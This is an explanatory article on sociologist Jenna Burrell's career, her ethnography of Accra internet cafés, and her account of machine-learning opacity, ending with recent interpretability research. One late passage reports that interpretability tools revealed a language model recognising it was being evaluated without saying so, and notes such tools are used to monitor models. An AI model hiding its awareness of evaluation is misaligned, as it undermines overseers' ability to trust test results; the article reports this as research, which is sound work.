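# Jenna Burrell: career and work, from Ghana's internet cafés to AI and power

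## Who is Jenna Burrell, and what posts has she held?

Jenna Burrell is a sociologist who studies how people adopt digital technology and adapt it to their own purposes, especially people far removed from the companies that design it. She is best known for a 2012 book on the young customers of internet cafés in Accra, the capital of Ghana, and for a 2016 article on why machine learning systems are hard to understand. In machine learning, developers fit a model to examples instead of writing the software's rules by hand. In August 2021 she became director of research at Data & Society, a nonprofit institute in New York that studies the social effects of data-centric technology and AI.

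She has since left that post. Data & Society's profile page, *Jenna Burrell*, lists her as an affiliate of the institute and a visiting researcher at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Interdisciplinary Information Studies. Affiliates are outside collaborators who work with the institute's staff (Data & Society, 2025). The profile is undated, so the year the Tokyo appointment began is unknown.

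Burrell's contributor page at Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology policy, and a similar page at Poynter, a journalism institute, still give her old title, director of research at Data and Society. The two biographies are nearly word for word the same, presumably because both outlets took them from Data and Society while she held the job and never updated them.

### Cornell and Intel

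Burrell started out in computing, with a BA in computer science from Cornell University. The year of the degree is uncertain, but she was publishing by 2000. According to *Jenna Burrell*, her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, she wrote all four of her papers from 2000 to 2002 with Geri Gay, a communication scholar at Cornell. Paul Treadwell also co-wrote the first, and Kiyo Kubo and Nick Farina co-wrote one of the last.

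The four papers concern ubiquitous computing, the idea that computers would spread from the desk into ordinary places and objects, and especially "context-aware" software. A context-aware program changes its behaviour according to the user's situation, usually their location. For example, a handheld museum guide might bring up notes on the nearest painting. Burrell was already interested in users as well as the machine. Her 2002 journal article with Gay, on a system called E-graffiti, is subtitled "evaluating real-world use of a context-aware system".

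Before her doctorate, Burrell worked at the chip maker Intel. *Jenna Burrell*, a biography on the website of the Connected Learning Alliance, an education network, gives her title as application concept developer in the People and Practices Research Group but doesn't date the job. She probably held it in the early 2000s, since her papers with Intel colleagues came out in 2003 and 2004 and her doctoral research included a United Nations conference in Accra in February 2005.

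Burrell's publications also first touched on ethnography in industry while she was at Intel. Ethnographers study people by observing and talking with them at length in their ordinary settings. The method comes from cultural anthropology, whose fieldworkers often lived in a remote village and treated it as containing a whole culture. In *The Field Site as a Network*, Burrell (2009) described how researchers traditionally arrived as outsiders and tried to become something close to members, so that they could understand events as insiders would. They also had to keep enough distance to analyse those events, and often did so simply by leaving.

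By the time Burrell wrote that article, the method had spread to sociology, media studies and education, and companies had begun using it to design products. Her sources on product design included "Design Ethnography", a 1999 article by Tony Salvador, Genevieve Bell and Ken Anderson. She had co-written a 2004 Intel paper with Salvador and, with Anderson, a 2008 article about Ghanaians living abroad.

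A chip maker has a commercial reason to pay for such work, because it gains if computing spreads to places that have little of it, and its engineers may know almost nothing about what people there do all day. Burrell's 2004 paper with John Sherry, Scott Mainwaring, Richard Beckwith and Salvador dealt with ubiquitous computing in workplaces other than offices. She also published two pieces on vineyards with Tim Brooke and Beckwith, a short conference paper in 2003 and a 2004 article, "Vineyard Computing", on sensor networks in agricultural production.

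*Unwired wine* (Beckwith, Teibel and Bowen, 2004), a companion paper from Intel, gives the clearest account of the steps in the vineyard work. The team began with ethnographic research to find out what was needed, then used it to design a wireless sensor network. They installed the network in a working vineyard and examined the readings for anything of agricultural use. Closely spaced temperature sensors let them track both the ripening of the fruit as heat accumulated and the damage from freezing. Burrell is not an author of that paper, but the shared subject and colleague and the dates make it likely that her research fed into the network. How much of the fieldwork was hers is unclear.

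### The doctorate and its date

After Intel, Burrell went to the London School of Economics (LSE) for a PhD in sociology. Her thesis, an ethnography of internet café use in Accra, became the basis of her reputation. The LSE's repository lists it as Burrell (2012), *Producing the internet and development*, and an older LSE catalogue entry for Burrell (2012) has a copyright notice for the same year, but the date still needs clarifying.

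A doctorate in 2012 would fit badly with the rest of her career. The journal that published her article on field sites in May 2009 listed her as an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley. In May 2012 MIT Press published *Invisible Users*, her book on Ghana's internet cafés. Universities sometimes appoint people who haven't finished a thesis, but it would be unusual to spend three years or more in a tenure-track job without a doctorate, and even more unusual to publish a book based on the doctoral research in the same year as the degree.

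The thesis itself, *Producing the Internet and Development*, suggests an earlier date. Its title page has no year, but the most recent works in its bibliography date from 2007, including a paper from that year's main conference on human-computer interaction. Burrell listed her article with Ken Anderson on Ghanaians abroad as "forthcoming", and *New Media & Society* published it in April 2008. She therefore probably finished the text in 2007 or early 2008.

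The most likely explanation for "2012" is that the LSE added a digital copy to its collection that year. The bibliography dates only the writing. The university may have conferred the degree some months after she finished the text, and the exact day is unsettled. For most purposes, the right date is "about 2007 or 2008" rather than 2012.

### The Berkeley School of Information

Burrell's longest appointment was at Berkeley's School of Information. An information school is a university department that studies how people and organisations produce, arrange, find and use information. In a 2025 job advertisement, UC Berkeley called information the school's core discipline and defined it, at its simplest, as "data with context". Information schools hire from both computing and the social sciences, so Burrell, a sociologist with a computer science degree who had worked at Intel, was an obvious fit.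 Burrell (2015), in *UC-Berkeley I-School job*, an advertisement sent to a sociologists' mailing list, invited applications for a post in "human-centered data science", an area that drew on human-computer interaction and other fields where social science meets technology.

She rose through all three of the usual American ranks there. The surviving evidence consists of dated mentions of her title, which put limits on each promotion without fixing it:

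- **Assistant professor** by May 2009. She still had the title on February 25, 2013, when Zuckerman (2013), in *Who Let All Those Ghanaians on the Internet?*, announced a talk of hers at the Berkman Center, an internet research centre at Harvard.
- **Associate professor** by October 12, 2015, when she signed the mailing-list post with that title.
- **Professor** by the time Data and Society announced her directorship, ahead of August 2021.

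Burrell's last promotion probably came between 2018 and 2021, though October 2015 is a more secure earliest date. Okune (2018), in *Jenna Burrell*, a profile for an exhibition on science and technology studies in Africa, called her an associate professor in August 2018, which would narrow the period to about three years. But the profile follows her Connected Learning Alliance biography almost sentence for sentence, and that biography accompanies an article from February 2016. Okune may have reused it without checking her rank.

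Her research at Berkeley went beyond the subjects of her two famous works. In 2009 she was studying how people in rural Uganda gave and shared mobile phones, and she published a journal article on the subject in 2010. She and Janaki Srinivasan re-examined the case of the fishers of Kerala, India, in a 2013 conference paper. She argued in 2014 and 2015, with Eric Baumer, Morgan Ames, Jed Brubaker and Paul Dourish, that researchers should study people who refuse, limit or give up a technology as well as those who use it.

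She then studied places closer to home. In the summer of 2015 she and her partners ran a four-week Minecraft camp for underprivileged children in Richmond, California, and in 2017 she and Ames published a study of Minecraft play and educational equity. From 2018 she studied digital inequality in the rural United States, partly with Zoe Kahn. By 2021 she was writing a second book, on rural communities that host fibre-optic cables and data centres.

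Burrell also trained researchers, including R. Stuart Geiger, who completed a Berkeley doctorate under her in December 2015. Geiger wrote an ethnography of automated software agents on platforms with user-generated content. Its title, as listed in Geiger's *Curriculum Vitae*, begins with "robots.txt", the name of the file that websites use to instruct such agents. The project applied Burrell's method to software at about the time she was turning to software herself with the opacity article. She later co-directed the Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Group (AFOG), a campus research group on algorithmic systems and equity.

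### The directorship at Data and Society

Burrell joined Data & Society as director of research, a post the institute had designed as a rotation to bring in senior, tenured academics for a limited period. In *Announcing Our Next Director of Research; Search for 2022-24 Role*, the institute explained that the design "takes advantage of academy norms", presumably meaning the custom that lets tenured professors take leave and return to a secure post. Each new director would come from a different field and bring different contacts.

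Sareeta Amrute, an anthropologist, had held the post since January 2019. She was to begin a Russell Sage fellowship in September 2021 and spend the year on her own research, while staying at the institute as principal researcher and head of a fellowship programme on race and technology. Burrell was to take leave from Berkeley and replace her from August 2021 to August 2022. According to a description still on Tech Policy Press, the job was to oversee the whole research programme and be responsible for its rigour and integrity.

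The same announcement opened a search for Burrell's successor. A committee led by Charlton McIlwain, a member of the institute's board, would choose the next director, who would start in autumn 2022 and serve for two to three years. Under that plan, Burrell would have returned to Berkeley before the end of 2022.

Data & Society's *Annual Report 2023* (2025) lists Burrell among the staff and researchers for 2023, which shows that she was still there but not what post she held, since the list omits job titles. The institute's next known announcement of an appointment to the directorship came in September 2024, two years after the longer term was due to begin. That is about what one would expect if Burrell had filled the term herself. How the extension came about is not public. The committee may have chosen her, or the search may have failed and left her in place.

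She also gave up her Berkeley professorship, most likely after August 2021 and before she left the directorship. In 2021 she was a professor on leave. Her biographies at Tech Policy Press and Poynter, written while she was still director, are worded in the past tense: she "was a professor" before joining the institute. That could be loose wording for someone on leave, but the institute's current profile also uses the past tense, long after a one-year leave would have ended, and lists no present tie to Berkeley. If she did resign while director, the rotation had stopped working as its designers intended, since the visiting professor no longer had a university post to return to.

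Burrell stopped being director of research sometime between 2023, when she was on the staff, and September 11, 2024, when Data & Society (2024) announced that Alice Marwick, a communication scholar and former fellow of the institute, had been appointed to the post. The announcement does not mention Burrell. In its review of 2024, Data & Society called her its "former Director of Research" when it credited her, Ranjit Singh and Patrick Davison as editors of *Keywords of the Datafied State*, an anthology on government and technology. Marwick was still director in October 2025 (Data & Society, 2025).

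## What did she find in the internet cafés of Accra?

Burrell went to Accra to study people who had taken up the internet without help from any aid agency. Most of the customers she met were young, had little money and went online to meet foreigners. They hoped to find friends, spouses, business partners, sponsors or someone who would help them get a visa. Some tried to swindle the people they met. Few of the customers, including the swindlers, got what they wanted.

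Accra had somewhere between 500 and 1,000 internet cafés, mostly small private businesses that charged by the hour, even though the World Bank counted Ghana among 18 poor, heavily indebted countries that qualified for debt relief. She chose Ghana because it contradicted much of what development agencies assumed about the internet in Africa, namely that hardly anyone used it and that those who did were either rich or relied on foreign-funded projects.

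### How she did the fieldwork

Burrell began with 17 interviews with Ghanaians in London. She then spent eight months in Accra, including January and February 2005, and returned for three weeks in February 2007. She did her research in six cafés. One was in La Paz, a quiet district on the outskirts, and three were in or beside Mamobi, a poor and crowded area in the centre. The fifth, BusyInternet, had 100 terminals and charged 12,000 cedis an hour (about 70p), roughly twice the rate of the small cafés. The last was in a women's dormitory at the University of Ghana.

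She interviewed 60 café users, nine attendants and six owners. Of these 75 people, 52 were men and 44 were between 21 and 30. She also watched 20 of them use the internet for about an hour each, usually after the interview, to compare what they did with what they had told her. In some cafés she captured browser histories to see which sites customers visited.

Much of the research took place away from the computers. Burrell treated her field site as a network of places and followed users to their homes, churches and workplaces. At one café, a young woman chatted online with her foreign husband. Burrell went with her to the market where she was learning hairdressing to prepare for moving abroad, and then to a Western Union office, where the woman collected money he had sent for a new mobile phone. Burrell couldn't follow the messages to the husband's end, so she studied what arrived on the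 screen in Accra.

Some customers thought Burrell was a CIA agent. The rumour was strongest in Mamobi, where the owner of one café hinted in late January 2005 that she should stop coming. Many people refused interviews or failed to turn up. To reach scammers, she hired a young Ghanaian, a keen internet user, who persuaded some of his friends to talk to her.

Being a foreigner also affected what people told her, since she was the kind of contact they were looking for. Several later asked her for gifts, help with their education or a share in a business. This makes the interviews less reliable as testimony, but she also experienced firsthand how users approached the strangers they met online.

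### Collecting foreigners

Email and chat took up most of the young customers' time. They called almost any foreign contact a "pen pal", including boyfriends, business partners and elderly patrons, and some kept many chat windows open at once. Time online was expensive for them. Saadiq (the names are pseudonyms), a secondary school student in Mamobi, received 2,000 cedis a day, about 10p, and saved half of it for several days to buy an hour online.

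They sought contacts for different reasons. Stephen, who was 21 and unemployed, wanted an invitation to travel abroad and dropped anyone who seemed unwilling to provide one. Daniel looked for people over 40, because contacts his own age had no money to buy him things. Some enjoyed the contact for its own sake. Daniel, his friend Kwaku and three schoolmates joined British Airways' frequent-flyer programme to receive the membership cards, though they had no plans to fly. They also competed to see who could order the most free goods from abroad.

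Burrell traced the appeal of the cafés to the position of young people in Accra. Many spent months waiting for exam results or for money to continue their schooling, and young men said they couldn't afford to marry. Their elders supervised them closely at home and at school, and the cafés were among the few places where nobody older was watching.

Young women had less of this freedom. Abiba, a 16-year-old whose family limited her time outside the house, disliked the advances of young men in the neighbourhood cafés. She started going to BusyInternet, where people left her alone, but it charged more, so she spent less time online.

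Many of the young users had never heard of Google. Frank used it to look for buyers for his aunt's glass beads, believing it was a directory of registered businesses. He typed in a description of the customers he wanted and used a program to extract email addresses from the results. One result was an electronic book about the 19th-century businessman John Jacob Astor, so Frank sent his sales pitch to the University of Virginia project that had published it.

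Poor computer skills partly explained this, but Burrell also saw a consistent idea that the internet was for meeting people who could answer questions, give advice or provide opportunities. Sometimes this worked well. A teenager called Charles asked an American friend to check scholarship offers for him in case they were scams. University students searched for information far more, and they also had better access to official channels for jobs, courses and visas. People who lacked that access searched most intensely for pen pals.

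### Scams and the stories about them

In the typical scam in Accra, a young man posed as a woman in a chat room or on a dating site and found a foreign boyfriend. He might recruit a sister or female friend to take phone calls and appear on the webcam. Once the boyfriend was attached, the scammer asked for money for a visa, a plane ticket or a relative's medical bills. This differed from the well-known "Nigerian" email, in which a supposed official offers a share of a hidden fortune. Other young men tried to buy goods with stolen credit card numbers and have them sent through someone in Britain or the United States.

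Burrell saw people attempt card fraud but never saw anyone succeed, and the scammers she interviewed had mostly failed. The stories people told made fraud sound much more promising. In one, a man posing as a woman persuaded an American to pay "her" fees at a university in the United States, then cancelled the enrolment and kept the $20,000 refund. He spent half on a house and put the rest into treasury bills.

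She argued that such rumours let their tellers portray the internet as powerful and its users as decent. The victims in the stories were often celebrities such as Oprah Winfrey, who would supposedly not miss the money, and the culprits were often Nigerians or people from another neighbourhood. Daniel, for example, first boasted that people in Ghana had got into a famous footballer's account, then insisted in the same conversation that it had happened in Nigeria.

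Young men who had made nothing from scamming still believed the stories about it. They concluded that they lacked some ingredient, such as "powerful" credit card numbers, which cost about $7 each in 2005. Burrell's evidence explains well why people kept trying, but it can't show how often scams paid. Successful scammers had good reason to avoid her, and she acknowledged that their absence probably made scamming look more hopeless than it was.

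### Gabby and the malams

Gabby, one of the scammers, is an example of how users explained failure. As a schoolboy he had written letters to foreign pen pals, saying his parents were dead and asking for money. By the time Burrell met him in late January 2005, he had spent several months in chat rooms pretending to be a woman. He thought the pretence was necessary. If he described his real background, he told Burrell, "you will not even want to talk to me."

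Gabby had earned nothing from his scams. He had considered prayer, but he wanted faster results, and "God answers prayers slowly". Friends who ran similar scams said malams had helped them, so he visited one in Nima, the neighbourhood next to Mamobi. A malam is a healer or teacher, and those Burrell described mixed Muslim and traditional practices.

The malam told Gabby that a spiritual block was keeping the money away. He decided that his girlfriend and an aunt were responsible. He found it suspicious that the aunt had travelled abroad twice despite having little education. He broke up with the girlfriend and paid the malam 350,000 cedis, about $38, or the price of nearly 60 hours in a small café. He also agreed to share any profits.

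In return he received a talisman to bury under a large stone and a potion to drink and bathe in twice a day for seven days. He was to give another 60,000 cedis to the poor outside a mosque. The malam warned him that the potion would work only when he asked for the money aloud by phone.

Several months later he still had no money, so he went to another malam, who gave him a potion to spray on his hands before he typed so that its power would pass through the keyboard. The two malams evidently disagreed about whether a spirit could act through online chat.

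To an outsider, Gabby seemed to be repeating a scam that didn't work. In his own view, he was changing a great deal about his relationships and his spiritual protection, which he considered as much a part of the system as the computer. Burrell did not present him as typical, but people with very different aims reasoned in a similar way. Alexander, a Pentecostal pastor in La Paz, used chat rooms to counsel foreigners and sometimes arranged to pray at the same time as them, around eleven at night. He believed that the internet brought distant people within reach and that a shared faith gave them a reason to trust one another.

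### Where the computers came from

The foreign companies that made the equipment were largely absent from Accra. Intel, Burrell's former employer, had no sales office or advertising campaign there. Small resellers and Ghanaian families living abroad supplied much of the hardware. Kelvin, a Liberian refugee who had opened a computer school in Ghana and later moved to the United States, bought used machines from American community colleges and shipped them back.

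The synopsis of Burrell's *Invisible Users* introduces second-hand computers alongside the café customers. Because these machines were cheap, owners could open a café with modest capital and charge prices that a student could occasionally afford. The machines also hid the customers from the industry. Burrell pointed out that when a relative bought a computer in London and sent it home, market researchers would count it as British consumption.

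### The World Summit comes to Accra

In February 2005, during Burrell's fieldwork, the United Nations held a three-day African conference in Accra to prepare for the World Summit on the Information Society, which was to conclude in Tunis that November. The organisers used "information society" to mean a society in which access to information technology would drive economic and social progress.

Burrell attended a conference whose organisers had promised to include ordinary citizens. But the conference centre stood behind a large gate, and the guards objected when she arrived in a local taxi. Inside, a group calling itself the African Civil Society complained that the organisers had denied it a speaking slot. She noticed that even these protesters used UN terms such as "multi-stakeholder framework". She called this ventriloquism, because the supposed beneficiaries of development could speak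 only if they spoke like development experts.

Internet cafés were about ten minutes by taxi from the conference. None of the café users Burrell interviewed knew it was taking place, and she had no record of any of them using the phrase "information society".

The conference speakers and the café users also disagreed about what Ghanaians lacked. The speakers saw a shortage of information as the main obstacle to growth. They expected better information to make farms, businesses and governments work better, so that the country would grow richer from within. Café users thought they were short of money, and that a sick person needed cash for the doctor more than a health website. They believed wealth was concentrated in Europe and North America, and that the way to reach it was to know someone there.

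Solid evidence supported the users' view. An economist at the Bank of Ghana found that people abroad had sent about $1 billion to the country in 2003, more than it received in either foreign direct investment or aid. Successful Ghanaians often told Burrell that a single contact had changed their lives. Kelvin had started his school with a loan from a businessman he had once sold books to. But migration could go badly. A taxi driver told her that he had paid £4,500 to get to London and sent home only £3,000 in three years before the police caught him.

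In Accra, prosperous people were used to requests for help from those they knew. Café users assumed that foreigners would respond in the same way, but they usually didn't. Faster connections would not have solved this problem, and the conference offered no solution to it.

### Why the users were "invisible"

The title of Burrell's *Invisible Users* (2012) refers partly to how others overlooked the café users. Engineers had not designed the technology for them, sales figures did not include them, and development reports described Africa as a place without computers. A library summary of the book gives the title a further meaning, that their invisibility limited how fully they could take part.

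Ghanaians who became visible online often met with hostility. Some chat partners left as soon as they learned where a person was from. Stephen described people who went offline when he greeted them, came back half an hour later to see whether he had gone, and left again if he was still there.

Scams by a few people made this worse for everyone. Burrell thought Westerners probably associated the internet in West Africa mainly with fraudulent email. Scammers chose roles they expected foreigners to believe, such as the needy orphan or the corrupt official's heir, so even a failed attempt reinforced a stereotype. On "scambaiting" websites, people tricked suspected scammers into posing for humiliating photographs, then described fraud as a product of Nigerian culture as a whole.

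Measures against fraud penalized honest users too. BusyInternet blocked all secure websites to stop card fraud, which kept customers from making legitimate purchases. Some foreign websites refused traffic from entire countries, a practice Burrell later examined in her work on algorithms. Prejudices older than the scams also contributed to exclusion. Her interviewees met people who feared disease in Africa or believed that Africans lived in trees.

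### The book and its reviewers

*Invisible Users* draws on a longer period of research than the thesis. Loureiro de Oliveira's *Review of Jenna Burrell* dates the fieldwork from 2004 to 2010, so it ended at least three years after the last visit in the thesis. The extra time matters because the thesis studied the cafés while the internet was still a novelty in Ghana.

White (2013), in *Invisible Users*, a review of Burrell's book for a journal of religious practice, highlighted "interpretive flexibility", the idea that a machine's design does not settle what it means or how people will use it. The review credited Burrell with enriching research on human-computer interaction. Jones (2012), in *Book review*, valued the book as a chance to think about "lives being constructed in bytes and bits". He found it ironic that a colleague he had never met had emailed to ask him to write about it. Gough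 (2013), in *Invisible Users*, reviewed the book for the *Journal of Modern African Studies*.

Loureiro de Oliveira called the investigation "intelligent and bold" and described its subject as the "non-elite youth" of Accra. That description fits the customers in Mamobi and La Paz, but 31 of the 75 thesis interviews came from BusyInternet and the university café, where customers were generally better off. Burrell added those two cafés because she had met so many similar young men at the first two. The comparison strengthens her claim that pen-pal hunting was tied to age and education, but it leaves fewer interviews to support her account of the poorer users.

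She also acknowledged that she left out private internet use in homes and offices, and spoke to few people who had rejected the internet or never tried it. Islam gets much less space than Christianity, although many of her interviewees in Mamobi were Muslims. She explained that they were less eager to discuss their faith with her, partly, she thought, because they were a maligned minority.

### From cafés to market prices

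Burrell's later research on development returned to the claim that poor people mainly lack information. A popular example was the argument that mobile phones would let farmers and fishers check prices in several markets, sell where the price was highest, and stop depending on what a middleman told them. Many projects that sent prices to farmers by text message were based on this argument.

In her thesis, Burrell cited a study by the geographer Ragnhild Overå of market traders in Accra and nearby Tema. The traders used mobile phones to negotiate prices, and also relied on them to maintain trust with partners, some of whom were lifelong friends. Those friendships reduced the risks of doing business.

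In "The Myth of Market Price Information" (2015), Burrell and Elisa Oreglia, who studied technology in rural China, argued that enthusiasm for price services went well beyond the evidence. They drew on fieldwork in Uganda and China. Rural producers cared about prices, but they also had to consider whether a buyer was reliable and whether they could risk damaging an existing relationship by selling to someone else.

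## Why did she turn to algorithms, and what did she argue?

Burrell's interest in algorithms probably grew out of the exclusion she had seen in Accra, where foreign websites' anti-fraud measures harmed honest café customers. Her computer science degree helped with her 2016 article on machine learning, since she could run and alter the code herself.

### Spam filters and blocked countries

One of the main examples in the 2016 article is a spam filter. In describing how people recognise spam, Burrell mentioned the "Nigerian 419" email, which promises a hidden fortune. She had met people in Accra who ran scams of their own, and that fieldwork may well explain her interest in spam. But the filter she examined was not trained on anything she had collected in Ghana, and the article's argument doesn't depend on her fieldwork there.

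A later experiment shows why such filters matter to people in West Africa. For *Spam filters are efficient and uncontroversial. Until you look at them*, AlgorithmWatch sent a few hundred emails to ten inboxes at five providers. Microsoft Outlook marked a Nigerian student's internship application as spam. When the testers removed the word "Nigeria" and resent it, the email reached the inbox.

Burrell returned to the subject of blocked countries in a 2019 article with Anne Jonas, a researcher at Berkeley's School of Information. They attended events for online security professionals and interviewed experts at length. Many websites block whole regions because much fraud seems to come from them. The professionals hoped to replace this crude method with one they considered fairer, machine learning that would tell good use from bad.

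Jonas and Burrell doubted that it would be. Regional blocking gives people a reason to behave in ways that security systems treat as suspicious. For example, someone in a blocked country might reach an online shop through a server elsewhere, and fraudsters also hide their locations. A model that learns from such behaviour could penalise the same people as before. It would also be harder to challenge than a rule against a whole country, which is easier to recognise as discrimination.

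### Three forms of opacity

An algorithm is a set of instructions for a computer. In machine learning, developers supply examples, often labeled with the right answers, and a training program adjusts the numbers in a model, called weights, until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. The weights then determine how the model treats new cases.

An algorithm is opaque when the people affected by its decisions cannot tell how or why it made them. They may not even know what information about them it used. In *How the machine 'thinks'*, Burrell (2016) divided opacity into three forms by cause, because a remedy for one may not help with another.

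The most familiar cause is deliberate secrecy. A company may want to protect a valuable product or hide something embarrassing, and governments keep secrets too. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since spammers could use the details of a filter to get past it. Burrell's remedies included regulation and audits. An auditor can examine a system in confidence, which gives the public some protection without revealing to spammers how the system works. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), which discusses how automated systems might explain their decisions, concedes that overcoming secrecy can be hard and is not always desirable.

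Another cause is what Burrell called technical illiteracy. Reading and writing code are specialist skills, so most people would learn little from a published program. The remedy is education, and Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019) lists broader teaching of coding and "computational thinking" among her recommendations. It also lists partnerships between computer scientists, social scientists, lawyers and experts in the field where the system is used. Burrell wanted programmers to become more aware of the consequences of their work.

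The remaining form affects experts too. It comes from a mismatch between the way a model works and the way people reason. A machine learning model may combine thousands of measurements at once, and training selects whatever combination gives accurate results, whether or not it makes sense to anyone. People need explanations that suit what Burrell called "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation", which means a manageable number of reasons, expressed in concepts they understand.

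She suggested two ways to deal with the mismatch. Developers can simplify a model by working out which measurements matter most and removing the rest, which the Virginia Tech summary calls feature extraction. Or investigators can test the results for discrimination without examining the mechanism. AlgorithmWatch used the second approach when it changed one word in an email, and it didn't need Microsoft's code or an understanding of the filter.

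Most systems involve more than one form of opacity. In a passage from the article quoted by the data ethics website dataethics.eu, Burrell concluded that the solution would "not be accomplished by a single tool or process". The right combination of audits, regulation, education and more transparent alternatives would depend on where people used the system.

### Why publishing the code is not enough

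Burrell demonstrated the mismatch with small programs like those students write in a machine learning course. One was a neural network that recognised handwritten digits. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons, each of which combines weighted numbers from the layer before. This one took in the brightness of every pixel in a small picture and gave its best guess of the digit shown, from 0 to 9. Training determined what each unit did in the "hidden" layer between the input and the output.

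A person might identify a 7 by its horizontal bar and diagonal stroke. Burrell turned the hidden units' weights into pictures to see whether the network divided up the problem in a similar way. She found that the units did not correspond to bars, ovals, diagonals or anything else a person would naturally mention. Nothing about the program was secret, and Burrell had the skills to read it, but although she could inspect every number, she could not say in ordinary terms why the network took a particular scrawl for a 7.

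Her spam filter was simpler. It ignored word order and grammar and recorded only which words from a fixed vocabulary appeared in a message, an approach that programmers call a "bag of words". Such a filter can reach its decision by computing a score:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here n is the number of words in the vocabulary. Each x is 1 if the message contains the corresponding word and 0 if it doesn't, each w is the weight learned for that word in training, and b is a constant. If the score is above zero, the filter marks the message as spam.

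If the filter's owner publishes the code, readers will find a general procedure for choosing weights, much like one for sorting film reviews. The code doesn't show what makes a message spam, because that depends on the emails used in training. If the owner also publishes the weights, readers will have a long list of words and numbers. In Burrell's filter, some of the words that counted most towards spam were ordinary ones like "our" and "click". People recognise a 419 letter by its story, but the filter loses the story when it reduces the letter to a bag of words.

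Burrell thought the difficulty came from combining code and data. A programmer can write clear code, and a person can read any one email in the training set, but it is hard to follow how the two together produce a decision.

The spam filter supports her argument less well than the digit network does. Because the filter only adds up weights, anyone who has them can calculate which words got a message marked as spam. That explanation is unsatisfying, though, because it doesn't show why a word like "our" should count against the sender. Commercial filters are harder to trace because they may use far more information and their owners retrain them as spammers change tactics.

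### Later versions of the argument

Other researchers have applied Burrell's categories widely. *Data over dialogue* (2025) uses one of them, which it calls "cognitive mismatch", to analyse how medical AI could affect relations between doctors and patients. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends her method from algorithms to the institutions that govern AI. It keeps her principle that different forms of opacity need different remedies, but proposes six forms, including one that arises when a company regulates itself.

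*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes between not understanding how a finished model reaches a prediction and not understanding how training produced that model. Full access to the training process doesn't solve the second problem. This supports Burrell's claim that openness has limits and extends it to training.

*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) offers a rival division of opacity based on data protection. "Shallow" opacity depends on who holds power, and "standard" opacity comes from the method of processing, so they roughly match Burrell's secrecy and mismatch. "Deep" opacity, which has no clear counterpart in her scheme, concerns what a dataset might reveal once someone applies new methods or adds more data. For example, a hospital could publish records that seem anonymous today without knowing what they will reveal in ten years.

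### Can researchers now see inside the models?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside trained models. Their work is a good test of Burrell's mismatch, because those who study their own company's models have the code, the weights and the technical skill. If they still can't explain a model, the reason isn't secrecy or technical illiteracy.

Two leading teams have moved away from seeking a full explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that their Google DeepMind group had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at the AI company Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had long aimed to break networks into understandable parts and show how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that a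 complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, showed how a translation of this kind can work. They recorded the lists of numbers a language model produces internally as it runs. One copy of the model learned to describe each list in words, and a second copy learned to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers were to the originals, the more information the description must have carried. In tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model recognised it was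 being evaluated but did not say so.

These translations are in words, as Burrell's human-scale reasoning requires, but they may not be accurate. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the numbers, not directly for being faithful to what the model is doing, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Using one language model to explain another is also awkwardly circular, because the translator is a neural network that nobody fully understands.

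Readable explanations can be entirely spurious. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistics of the time found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues pointed out that several popular interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

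The strongest recent evidence against Burrell comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had believed. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found that even by its most generous measure, only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable. Using better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% had one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

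Cammarata also re-examined an older image-recognition network, InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed almost entirely unintelligible. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. The strange patterns Burrell found in the hidden units of her digit network may therefore have come from that network's design rather than from machine learning in general.

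Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and warns against taking the percentages too literally, but others have reached similar results. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026) found that neurons could be described concisely and their activity predicted. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than software trained for the task.

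Burrell therefore seems to have been too pessimistic about understanding the parts of a neural network, but she may still be right about the whole. Qwen3-32B has more than a million neurons, and labeling each one does not explain how they combined to produce a particular answer. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly argues that someone may be able to understand how a system works in principle, yet be unable to examine it in practice because it has too many connections. And a person turned down for a loan by a bank's model will probably have neither the model nor the tools to study it.

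### The Berkeley group on fairness and opacity

Burrell pursued these questions at Berkeley through the Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Group (AFOG), originally called a working group. She directed it with Deirdre Mulligan, a scholar of technology law and policy at the School of Information. Its founding date is uncertain, but it held its first summer workshop on June 15, 2018.

The group brought together teachers and students from across the campus. According to Data & Society, they studied how people could design, use or regulate algorithmic systems to make society more just. In her 2016 article, Burrell likewise recommended both technical and legal remedies and wanted specialists from different fields to work together.

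In *Report from the first AFOG Summer Workshop*, which the group published in August 2018, Burrell, Mulligan and Kluttz (2018) thanked Google Trust & Safety for intellectual and financial support. That division deals with abuse of Google's services, so it had practical knowledge of the systems the group was studying. It also had an interest in the group's conclusions.

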